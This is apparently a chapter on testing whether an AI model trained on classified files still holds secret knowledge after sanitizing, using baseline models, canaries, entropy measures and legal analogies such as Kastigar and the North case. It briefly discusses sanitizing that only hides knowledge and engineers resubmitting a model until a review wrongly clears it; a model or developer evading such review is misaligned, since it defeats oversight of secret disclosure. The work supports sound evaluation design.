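A mosaic claim can be impossible to refute. Suppose an official withholds the foundry's salt invoices because a rival might combine them with other facts to work out a secret. The official doesn't have to identify the other facts or describe the secret. If a critic points out that the invoices look harmless, the official can agree, since every piece of a mosaic looks harmless. If the invoices leak and nothing bad happens, the rival may not have found the other facts yet.

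The government replies that judges and critics can't see the whole picture. A federal appeals court accepted this in 1972, in a passage that Quist quotes: "What may seem trivial to the uninformed, may appear of great moment" to someone with a broad view. Another appeals court wrote in 1978 that intelligence work in the computer age mostly meant fitting together thousands of innocuous pieces. The government can also argue that naming the missing pieces in public would complete the mosaic for everyone. An official therefore has good reason to explain the claim to a judge in private, but still needs to have a specific mosaic in mind.

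An AI model makes some of these claims testable. On the classified network, officials would first write down which pieces worry them and what conclusion the pieces lead to, which commits them to a claim that could turn out to be wrong. The reviewer would then give a baseline model all the pieces in 100 separate attempts, and leave out the disputed piece in 100 more. If the disputed piece is the salt invoices, and the model reaches the conclusion 40 times with them and 38 times without them, they add very little. If it succeeds 40 times with them and twice without them, the officials were right to worry. The test can't prove that a piece is harmless, because even when the model fails both ways, a stronger model or a patient rival might still succeed.

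### A sensitive collection or a new conclusion

People who design secure databases distinguish between aggregation and inference. Aggregation is a problem when a collection is more sensitive than any of its entries. For example, each of the foundry's 900 customers may say publicly that it bought a bell there, but a rival who compiled those statements into a complete list could try to poach them all. Inference is a problem when the entries imply something that none of them states, as the tin purchases and the foundry's output do.

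The Energy Department's rules on compilation and association draw nearly the same distinction. The exception is selection, which the regulation treats as compilation although it works more like inference. An expert who selects one of several public claims gives readers new information by showing which one the expert believes.

To check for aggregation, the reviewer has to compare how many facts the sanitized model and the baseline can each produce. Suppose the sanitized model can name 850 of the 900 customers under repeated questioning. If the baseline can name 840, the classified training added little to the list. If the baseline can name only 300, the other 550 probably came from the foundry's files. Checking the names separately would miss this, because a public citation exists for each one. The reviewer should also check whether the sanitized model stops adding names when the list is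 complete, since knowing that a list is complete is additional knowledge.

In a 1987 case that the chapter describes, an appeals court asked for a similar comparison. The Defense Department had classified bulletins of research abstracts as compilations. The court sent the case back to the trial court to find out, among other things, whether a significant number of the entries also appeared in a catalog available at public libraries.

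When a conclusion might be inferred from public facts, the reviewer should write out the premises and the step that connects them. The reviewer can then ask the baseline about each premise and about the conclusion, to see whether it lacks a fact or can't do the reasoning.

Whether public facts imply a secret also depends on how precise they are. If the customs record and the annual report could each be off by 2 percent, the true share of tin lies between 2.058/10.2 and 2.142/9.8, or roughly 20.2 to 21.9 percent. In the foundry example, the government has already declassified the range of 20 to 22 percent, so records this rough imply something anyone may know. The same division would imply the secret if the records were exact.

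A database can partly protect itself by tracking what each user has already learned and refusing the question that would complete an inference. A laboratory could do this with a model on its own computers, but once it has released the weights, it can't see the questions users ask.

### A model that named a city nobody had told it about

A model can combine public facts during training as well as when it answers a question. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can learn something that no training document states.

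The researchers chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and replaced each name with a label such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between a labeled city and a known one. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that a nearby city wouldn't reveal the answer, and added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized. They trained ten models, each with different labels, in a single pass over about 5,000 statements per labeled city.

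After training, the researchers asked the models which city the label stood for, without providing any of the distances or letting them reason in writing. On average, the models named the right city 56 percent of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. Given a choice between local foods from the hidden city's country and from neighboring countries, they assigned 57 percent probability to the right food.

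The other experiments used different kinds of clues:

| Training examples | What the models inferred |
|---|---|
| Single inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed arithmetic functions | Definitions of most of the simple functions, written as code; they struggled with more complex ones |
| Single flips of weighted coins | Whether a coin came up heads 70 or 80 percent of the time; the researchers could tell the two groups of models apart in 22 of 24 cases |
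| Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones were odd or even | The hidden values, with about 80 percent probability on the correct ones |
| Outputs from two functions mixed together, with no names | Which two functions, better than chance but poorly |

A single flip reveals almost nothing about which kind of coin produced it. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell the two kinds apart with 90 percent confidence, so a censor reading the training data one flip at a time would find nothing to delete. A reviewer of nuclear training data may face the same problem.

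The models did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt instead of training on them. This matters for replaying a derivation, because a baseline given library documents in its prompt might fail to reach a conclusion that it would have reached after training on them. The gap is probably smaller for current models, which can work through the documents in writing before they answer.

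Treutlein and colleagues used thousands of uniform examples to teach each hidden fact, whereas real clues take many forms and are scattered among irrelevant text. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together hidden facts in a setting that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model would miss.

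### What deleting a document leaves behind

Deleting the document that states a fact may not be enough if the model can infer the fact from other documents. Suppose the foundry's engineers remove the memo about cooling bells in salt water and retrain the model. The files still contain invoices for salt, complaints about rusty tanks and an order for a thermometer that works in brine. A keyword filter that searches for "salt water" near "bell" would find the memo but miss these other documents.

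The resulting knowledge is derivable if the invoices and complaints are also on public websites, because a baseline trained on those websites has the same chance of working out the answer. If these clues exist only in the foundry's files, the knowledge is residual, even though the sanitized model never trained on a sentence that mentions cooling bells in salt water.

Like repeated test reports, scattered clues are hard to trace one at a time, so the reviewer has to remove them in groups before retraining. It makes sense to group them by what they reveal. For example, the reviewer might remove everything from the purchasing department about the cooling shed. Only someone who knows both the secret and the archive can choose these groups.

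A laboratory could prepare for this by scattering a canary across many documents. Before the classified training, it would add a few thousand invented delivery notes that give distances to "Depot 418" from known towns but never its location. The engineers would be told to remove the depot's location from the model, but wouldn't see the notes. If the sanitized model can still identify the town where the depot is, the treatment failed to remove a fact the model can infer. An ordinary canary can't test for this because the model only has to repeat it. As with other canaries, the reviewer should also ask the question before sanitizing.

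### Knowing which public claim is right

The hardest combination to detect contains only public facts. A model that has lost every sentence it learned from the secret files may still identify which public claim is correct.

Suppose ten handbooks recommend ten different temperatures for pouring bell bronze, from 1,050 to 1,140 degrees in steps of 10, and nothing in the public literature favors one over another. The foundry uses 1,090. When asked for the best temperature, the baseline gives each of the ten values a probability of 10 percent. The sanitized model gives 1,090 a probability of 70 percent and each of the other nine 3.3 percent.

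The difference can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The uncertainty in a set of probabilities is

*H* = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The baseline's entropy is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. For the sanitized model, the favored value contributes 0.36 bits and the other nine together contribute 1.47, for a total of 1.83. The sanitized model's entropy is about 1.5 bits lower, although every value it could give is in a public handbook.

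| | Baseline | Sanitized model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 1,090 degrees | 10% | 70% |
| Probability of each other value | 10% | 3.3% |
| Uncertainty | 3.32 bits | 1.83 bits |
| Average number of castings to find the right value | 5.5 | 2.5 |

The last row assumes that a rival tries the temperatures in order from the model's highest-ranked to its lowest, and that the top-ranked one is right 70 percent of the time. In the other 30 percent of cases the rival needs an average of six castings, so the overall average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.5. Saving three castings is a minor advantage for a bell-maker, but it would be a large one if each attempt cost as much as a weapons program's experiments do.

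Small advantages also multiply. If a process depends on four independent choices of this kind, there are 10,000 combinations. The baseline picks the right one 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent (0.7⁴) for the sanitized model.

The 1.5 bits measure only how confident the model has become in one value, whether or not that value is right. If the foundry uses 1,090 degrees, the probability of the truth has risen sevenfold, a gain of log₂ 7, or 2.8 bits. If it uses one of the other nine values, the probability of the truth has fallen to a third of what it was, a loss of 1.6 bits. If the model is right 70% of the time, as its confidence implies, the average gain is 0.7 × 2.8 − 0.3 × 1.6, or 1.5 bits. Because a confidently wrong model does not reveal the secret, a reviewer who knows the right answer should use the gain or loss on that answer.

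The Energy Department's regulation allows a selection of unclassified information to be classified if it merits it. Quist's rule would also allow this, since picking out the reliable figure is an expert compiler's work. A model from a weapons laboratory might also give the figure some authority, as the government's sworn statements did for Morland's article.

### Testing for a preference

The reviewer needs questions on which public sources disagree. Someone who doesn't know the right answers should collect the competing claims from the library, so that the true one isn't worded more carefully than the others. Graders with clearances then record which claim is true before anyone sees the models' answers. The ten temperatures are an unusually tidy example. For most questions the public literature will favor some claims over others, so the reviewer should compare the sanitized model's answers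 with the baseline's, not with an even split.

If the operators can read the models' probabilities directly, they should. Otherwise they can ask each question a hundred times in fresh conversations and count the answers. If the prompt lists the candidates, the operators should change their order each time.

A single question proves little, because many models sound more certain than they should, and classified training might make a model more decisive without adding any knowledge. A model with no relevant knowledge that always settles firmly on one of ten values will still be right a tenth of the time, or about three times in 30 questions. If the sanitized model is right nine times in 30, the probability of doing at least that well by luck is about 1 in 500, provided the questions are independent.

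Besides luck, another innocent explanation is that the sanitized model may be able to calculate which temperature works. The physics twin helps rule this out. If the twin favors 1,090 degrees just as strongly, the preference is probably derivable. Arbitrary choices, such as which of two equivalent suppliers to use, are again stronger evidence of leftover classified knowledge.

A preference may also show up only in practical tasks. Engineers usually train a model on direct questions, and it may learn to answer those with a balanced survey of the ten handbooks. The reviewer should also ask it to write a program that simulates the casting and check which default temperature it chooses. If the default is 1,090 degrees, a user who runs the program will get that value even if the model never claims it is correct. The reviewer can also describe two handbooks that disagree and ask which experiment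 is worth repeating.

### Why a citation for every sentence isn't enough

Checking every sentence a model writes for a public citation can detect facts nobody has published, such as the foundry's cooling method. It can't detect when the model reveals a secret by choosing the right option from several published ones. A handbook exists for 1,090 degrees, but handbooks exist for the other nine temperatures too, so both models would pass with a perfect score.

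The check fails because it examines one answer at a time, but the evidence is in how often the model gives each answer. The check can even make matters worse, because if a laboratory releases only answers with citations and the sanitized model picks the citations, readers will receive the correct handbook and none of the wrong ones.

Engineers who find a preference should train the sanitized model until its answers are distributed like the baseline's, so it still gives the secret value about one time in ten. Training it never to mention 1,090 degrees would reveal more than the preference did. A baseline that gives the value 10 percent of the time would fail to mention it in a hundred answers only about once in 38,000 trials, so anyone who noticed the gap could be nearly sure it was deliberate. The missing temperature would then reveal all 3.32 bits.

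## Reaching a verdict when the evidence is mixed

The tests in a review can disagree. In the foundry example, the sanitized model got more arbitrary details right than the baseline, but the baseline might work out the rim thickness unaided, and a search of the foundry's files might find no source for a suspicious answer about nickel. The reviewer still has to reach a single decision, because a laboratory either releases a model's weights or keeps them.

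The table starts with a single question. A model "gives" an answer if it is right clearly more often than guessing would explain.

| Sanitized model | Baseline | What this supports | Likely next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer | Gives the answer | Derivable knowledge, or a leak that both models trained on | Search the public training data; find out whether the answer is still classified |
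| Gives the answer | Doesn't give it | Residual knowledge, unless skill or luck explains it | Trace the answer; ask the physics twin and other baselines |
| Doesn't give it | Gives the answer | Sanitizing removed the knowledge, or only hid it | Count refusals; give both models the same harmless extra training and ask again |
| Doesn't give it | Doesn't give it | No sign of residual knowledge on this question | Reword the question; count the result toward the limit for the whole archive |

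A yes-or-no result doesn't show how often a model gets the answer right. Suppose the sanitized model gives the right rim thickness in 90 conversations out of 100 and the baseline in 5. Someone using the baseline would have to pick the right figure out from 95 wrong ones. The reviewer should treat a difference that large as a sign of possible residual knowledge, even though the baseline sometimes succeeds.

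### How much a flagged answer proves

Suppose a tracing test, such as a search for fingerprints, flags 90 percent of residual answers and 10 percent of derived ones. That sounds accurate. But if only 5 percent of the sanitized model's correct answers are residual, most of the flags are false alarms. Out of 1,000 correct answers, 50 are residual and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 derived answers. The chance that a flagged answer is residual is therefore

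45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32 percent

An unflagged answer is residual about 0.6 percent of the time (5 out of 860). If a flagged answer is also flagged by a separate test with the same accuracy, the chance that it is residual rises to 81 percent, provided the two tests' errors are independent. Their errors are not independent if both tests rely on the same baseline, because both will flag any answer that the baseline missed by chance.

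The verdict depends as much on the 5 percent starting estimate as on the test, and that estimate changes with the group of answers. In the earlier paired test, the sanitized model alone gave eight arbitrary details and the baseline alone gave one, so probably about seven of the eight were residual. If the tracing test flags one of those eight, the chance that it is residual rises to about 98 percent, but even without a flag it is still about 44 percent. The tracing test has to use evidence other than the baseline's failure here, or the reviewer will count that failure twice.

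Weak flags can together be strong evidence about the model as a whole. If sanitizing had worked perfectly, the test would flag about 100 of the 1,000 answers, with a standard deviation of 9 or 10. The 140 flags in the example are about four standard deviations above that. The reviewer could therefore be nearly certain that the model had retained something while being unsure about every answer. This depends on knowing the false-alarm rate well, since a clean model would also produce about 140 flags if the true rate were 14 percent.

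The laboratory should decide how much risk of a leftover secret to accept by comparing how harmful each kind of mistake would be. For example, if wrongly releasing a model is 50 times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the laboratory should withhold the model whenever the chance that it retains a damaging secret is above 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. The ratio of 50 is invented, and choosing the real one is a policy decision that the reviewer shouldn't make alone.

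### Who has to prove it

American criminal courts have had a similar problem for decades. The government can force someone to testify by promising not to use the testimony against them, which is called use immunity. If prosecutors later charge that person, they may have learned something from the testimony even if they never quote it. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court required the prosecution to prove that its evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the testimony, not just to answer signs of contamination as they come up. *Derivative Use Immunity*, a page in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, quotes the Court's description of this requirement as an "affirmative duty".

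Oliver North's case showed how demanding the rule can be. In July 1987 North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under use immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. He testified for six days on live television. Lawrence Walsh, the independent prosecutor, then had to build a case without any help from that testimony. For weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), his team was under orders not to watch television, read newspapers or discuss North with friends or family. But officials who later gave evidence in the case had watched the hearings. A jury convicted North on three counts in 1989.

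Gerhard Gesell, the trial judge, thought it didn't matter if broadcasts of North's testimony had refreshed a witness's memory, as long as the witness testified truthfully. He saw no way to find out what the witness would otherwise have remembered, except perhaps by holding a trial before the trial. In July 1990 the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside in *United States v. Oliver L. North*. The majority replied that the rule concerns "use", not "truth", and that a trial before the trial might be exactly what the Constitution required. The court ordered a hearing that would go witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. Prosecutors could succeed by showing that a witness had never encountered North's testimony, or that they had recorded the witness's account before the exposure ("canned" it).

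When Walsh asked the judges to reconsider, they answered in the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990) that keeping prosecutors away from the testimony does not prove that it left the witnesses' evidence unaffected, and that the defendant can't be required to prove that it had an effect. A witness who honestly could not tell how much the broadcasts had affected them would be a grave problem for the prosecution. The first witness at the new hearing, North's former boss Robert McFarlane, came close to this when he testified that North's "riveting" appearance had colored his own account. Walsh gave up the case, as the Los Angeles Times' *Charges Against North Dismissed* (1991) reported.

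A laboratory that wants to release a sanitized model is in much the same position as the prosecution. It chose to expose the model to the secrets, it wants to benefit from the result, and only it can keep the records that would settle the question. It should therefore have to prove that the model is clean. The equivalence test in the score comparison already places the burden of proof on the laboratory.

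The laboratory could also borrow the idea of canned testimony by having a reviewer put thousands of questions to the saved checkpoint and seal its answers before the classified training begins. If the checkpoint was clean, no answer in that record can have come from the classified files. The engineers' assurances are much weaker evidence. According to a summary of the Second Circuit's *United States v. Allen* (2017), a bare denial can't remove the doubt about a witness who materially changed their story after substantial exposure to a defendant's compelled testimony.

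Too strict a burden of proof would prevent any model trained on secrets from ever leaving the classified network. Chief Judge Wald made a similar objection in her appeals court dissent in *United States v. Oliver L. North*, writing that her colleagues had turned a limited immunity into a sweeping one. A dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* drew nearly the opposite lesson, warning that even an honest prosecutor cannot be certain that none of hundreds of employees used the testimony in a forbidden way. A laboratory director who vouches for a baseline has the same problem, because one engineer may have pasted a classified paragraph into its training data. A workable rule would require the laboratory to prove that any advantage is below a tolerance set in advance, and to produce the records behind its claim.

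The laboratory should also have to report every attempt to pass review. Suppose each review wrongly clears a bad model 5 percent of the time. If engineers make small changes and resubmit the model, with fresh questions each time, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reviews clears a bad model is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

None of this applies to a private company whose model trained only on public text. The company never accepted any secrets, and the First Amendment gives it a strong claim to publish, so the government should have to prove its case.

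### Where a model differs from a witness

Judge Gesell could not find out what McFarlane would have remembered if he had never watched the hearings. A laboratory can get closer to that kind of answer with a model, because it can train a second model on the same physics without the classified files and ask it the same question.

In other respects the reviewer is worse off. McFarlane could describe what had influenced him, and his answer effectively decided the case, whereas a model's account of its own sources is unreliable. A court can also exclude one contaminated answer and keep the rest of a witness's testimony, but a single piece of knowledge cannot be removed as cleanly from a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can keep questioning the model.

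The court's standard of proof is too low for a release. Prosecutors only have to show that their evidence is more likely than not to be clean. By that standard, a flagged answer with a 32 percent chance of being residual would pass, because it is 68 percent likely to be derived. A release needs stronger proof because disclosing a secret can't be undone, whereas wrongly excluding evidence may lose a conviction.

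The *North* ruling's definition of contamination, on the other hand, is too broad. It can bar prosecutors from using a witness's truthful account of facts the witness already knew, if the protected testimony helped the witness recall them. A sanitized model that learned the foundry's figure for tin from the secret files would probably fail this test, although the figure counts as derivable. An independent source also does not make an answer about nuclear weapons unclassified, though it does make evidence usable in court.

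### Separating people instead of examining memories

Engineers who want to reproduce a rival's product without infringing its copyright often use clean-room engineering, which avoids the question of whether they relied on memory of the original. One team studies the original and describes what it does. Another team, which has never seen the original, builds a new version from the description. In 1982 Compaq used this method to reproduce the BIOS, the built-in program that starts an IBM personal computer.

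A lawsuit between two chipmakers produced something close to a baseline. Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), Intel pointed to similar errors in both versions and to NEC's unusual speed and thin documentation. NEC argued that the hardware had forced its programmers into similar choices. For the trial, an engineer with no access to either company's microcode wrote his own version for the same hardware. Tech Monitor reported that NEC called the result very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

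In 1989 the judge ruled that microcode can be copyrighted but that NEC had not infringed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. For a reviewer, the shared errors were possible evidence of copying, and the engineer's work was a baseline for comparison. Two companies could disagree about the same baseline because nothing in the code determines how similar is too similar. A reviewer can avoid some of that argument by setting the tolerance before anyone sees the model's answers. Tech Monitor concluded from the ruling that a company making equivalent chips would probably need records to show that its engineers had no access to the original code.

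The method is harder to apply when the engineer is an AI model. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes a dispute over chardet, a program that detects a text file's character encoding. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite it and released the new version under a more permissive license. Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original, objected that Blanchard knew the old code far too well. Blanchard conceded that there had been no clean room, but argued that the separation was only a means to an end and that he could measure the result directly. A plagiarism detector had found at most 1.29 percent similarity between the new version and the previous release, whereas other versions had scored between 80 and 93 percent.

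Willison leaned toward thinking the rewrite was legitimate but found both sides credible. One complication was that Claude had very likely trained on chardet's public code, so separating the people involved would not have undone the model's exposure to it.

Blanchard is in a similar position to a laboratory with a sanitized model. Both have to prove independence from something they have already seen, and both would rather measure the result than rely on the process. But his measurement suits copyright, which protects how a programmer wrote something and not the underlying ideas, while classified information stays secret however it is worded.

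The same difference rules out a nuclear version of Compaq's method. Compaq's first team could describe everything the BIOS did because the law allowed the other team to know it. If cleared staff described everything in a secret file, their description would also be classified. Clean-room separation can therefore help a laboratory build its baseline, but it can't remove classified knowledge from a model already trained on the files.

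### When the baseline gives the same classified answer

Suppose the baseline gives the rim thickness as often as the sanitized model does, and the government has never declassified that figure. The technical question is settled, but people can still disagree about whether the laboratory should release the model.

The case for release is that only the added risk should count. If a rival foundry can already get the figure from a commercial model, it gains nothing by getting it from the laboratory's. California's SB 53 uses a similar idea. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It requires their developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, "catastrophic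 risk" excludes the risk from a model's output if the public can get substantially similar information elsewhere.

The exclusion is of limited help to the laboratory because the information has to be available "from a source other than a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model of the kind under review. A published handbook would therefore count, but not a baseline model's answer. This limit is sensible because without it, one company could release a model because a competitor's model already gave the same answer, and the competitor could use that release to justify its next one. The exclusion narrows what developers must treat as catastrophic but does not permit anyone to publish nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson think the Atomic Energy Act may override state rules on nuclear information altogether, partly because it has no clause preserving the states' authority.

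The case against release begins with the Act, which makes no exception for secrets that other models can derive. Release also risks confirmation, which did so much harm in 1979. A foreign scientist with a figure from a commercial model doesn't know whether to trust it, and may trust it more if a weapons laboratory's model gives the same figure. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein said that Soviet scientists used information from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied on the wartime bomb project, partly to check their own work, and not as a blueprint.

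Supporters of release have a strong reply to the worry about confirmation. If the sanitized model gives the same answers as the baseline, equally often and with the same mistakes, its agreement adds no information. As for the law, the department can declassify the figure, and the baseline's performance is better evidence of what outsiders know than an official's intuition. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that people inside the secrecy system are very poor at telling real secrets from facts that are classified but also on Wikipedia.

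The best reply is that readers cannot verify the match. They know that the model comes from a weapons laboratory and may have trained on the true figure, and the evidence that would correct that impression is classified. A foreign government has no reason to take the laboratory's word. The commercial model's answer may also become unavailable, because its developer can add a guardrail if people reach the model only through the company's servers. Nobody can add one to weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

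The argument for release is therefore strongest when the baseline is a freely downloadable model that gives the answer reliably and without hints. It is much weaker when the baseline is a commercial model whose guardrails the company removed for the review, since ordinary users can't get that version. The reviewer can help the department decide by reporting how often each baseline gave the answer, what prompting it needed and who can use it.

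### What the review itself can give away

Suppose the foundry's engineers started from a model that anyone can download. They release the sanitized version and publicly report that it scored 4 points higher than the original on cooling questions and no higher on any other subject. The gap is within the tolerance, and the report contains no secret. A rival then asks both models 1,000 questions about bells and finds 300 answers that differ, mostly because of wording and luck. The report lets the rival go straight to the 20 that concern cooling instead of investigating all 300.

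Publishing scores for single questions would be even worse. If the foundry published that only the sanitized model had answered question 14 correctly, anyone who knew the question could ask both models and see which answer was right. Even without the question, a rival who knew that the paired count was 8 to 1 would learn to trust the sanitized model when the two disagreed. The gap helps a reader choose between the models' answers, just as a model's preference for one of ten published temperatures helps a reader choose among them.

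Separate disclosures can also reveal more together than they do individually. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that the government once sent him two copies of the same classification guide. Different people had redacted them slightly differently, and by combining the copies he could sometimes read the full text. The same could happen if a laboratory released differently sanitized models to universities and industry. If one model answered a question and the other didn't, the difference would indicate where the sensitive material is.

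A reviewer could probably publish the method, the types of baseline, the date on which the public training data ends and the tolerance, provided that none of these names a sensitive subject. Scores on the unclassified physics questions should also be safe, since the answers aren't secret. Results for canaries should be safe once the laboratory no longer needs them for testing. For the secret questions, the report should give one verdict on the whole model, in wording agreed before the test. "The advantage was below the tolerance" is better than "the advantage was 2 points", and much better than a table of subjects. Leaving a subject out of the table would draw attention to it, which is also why the department's "no comment" policy favors one reply for a whole topic.

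The scores by subject, the paired counts, the traced answers and the list of failed attempts belong in a classified record. Someone outside the laboratory, with a clearance and no stake in the release, should check that record and repeat some of the tests. Otherwise the public verdict would depend entirely on the word of the organization that wants the model released.

A failure is harder to announce. Saying only that the model did not pass reveals little while it stays on the classified network, where outsiders can't query it. But if the engineers sanitize it again and release it a year later, readers will know that it once contained secrets that ordinary sanitizing failed to remove, and some will try to recover them with further training. The laboratory also can't explain much about the failure. Wellerstein thinks reasonable people would accept many refusals if officials explained the danger,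 but he points out that the explanation would often reveal the secret.
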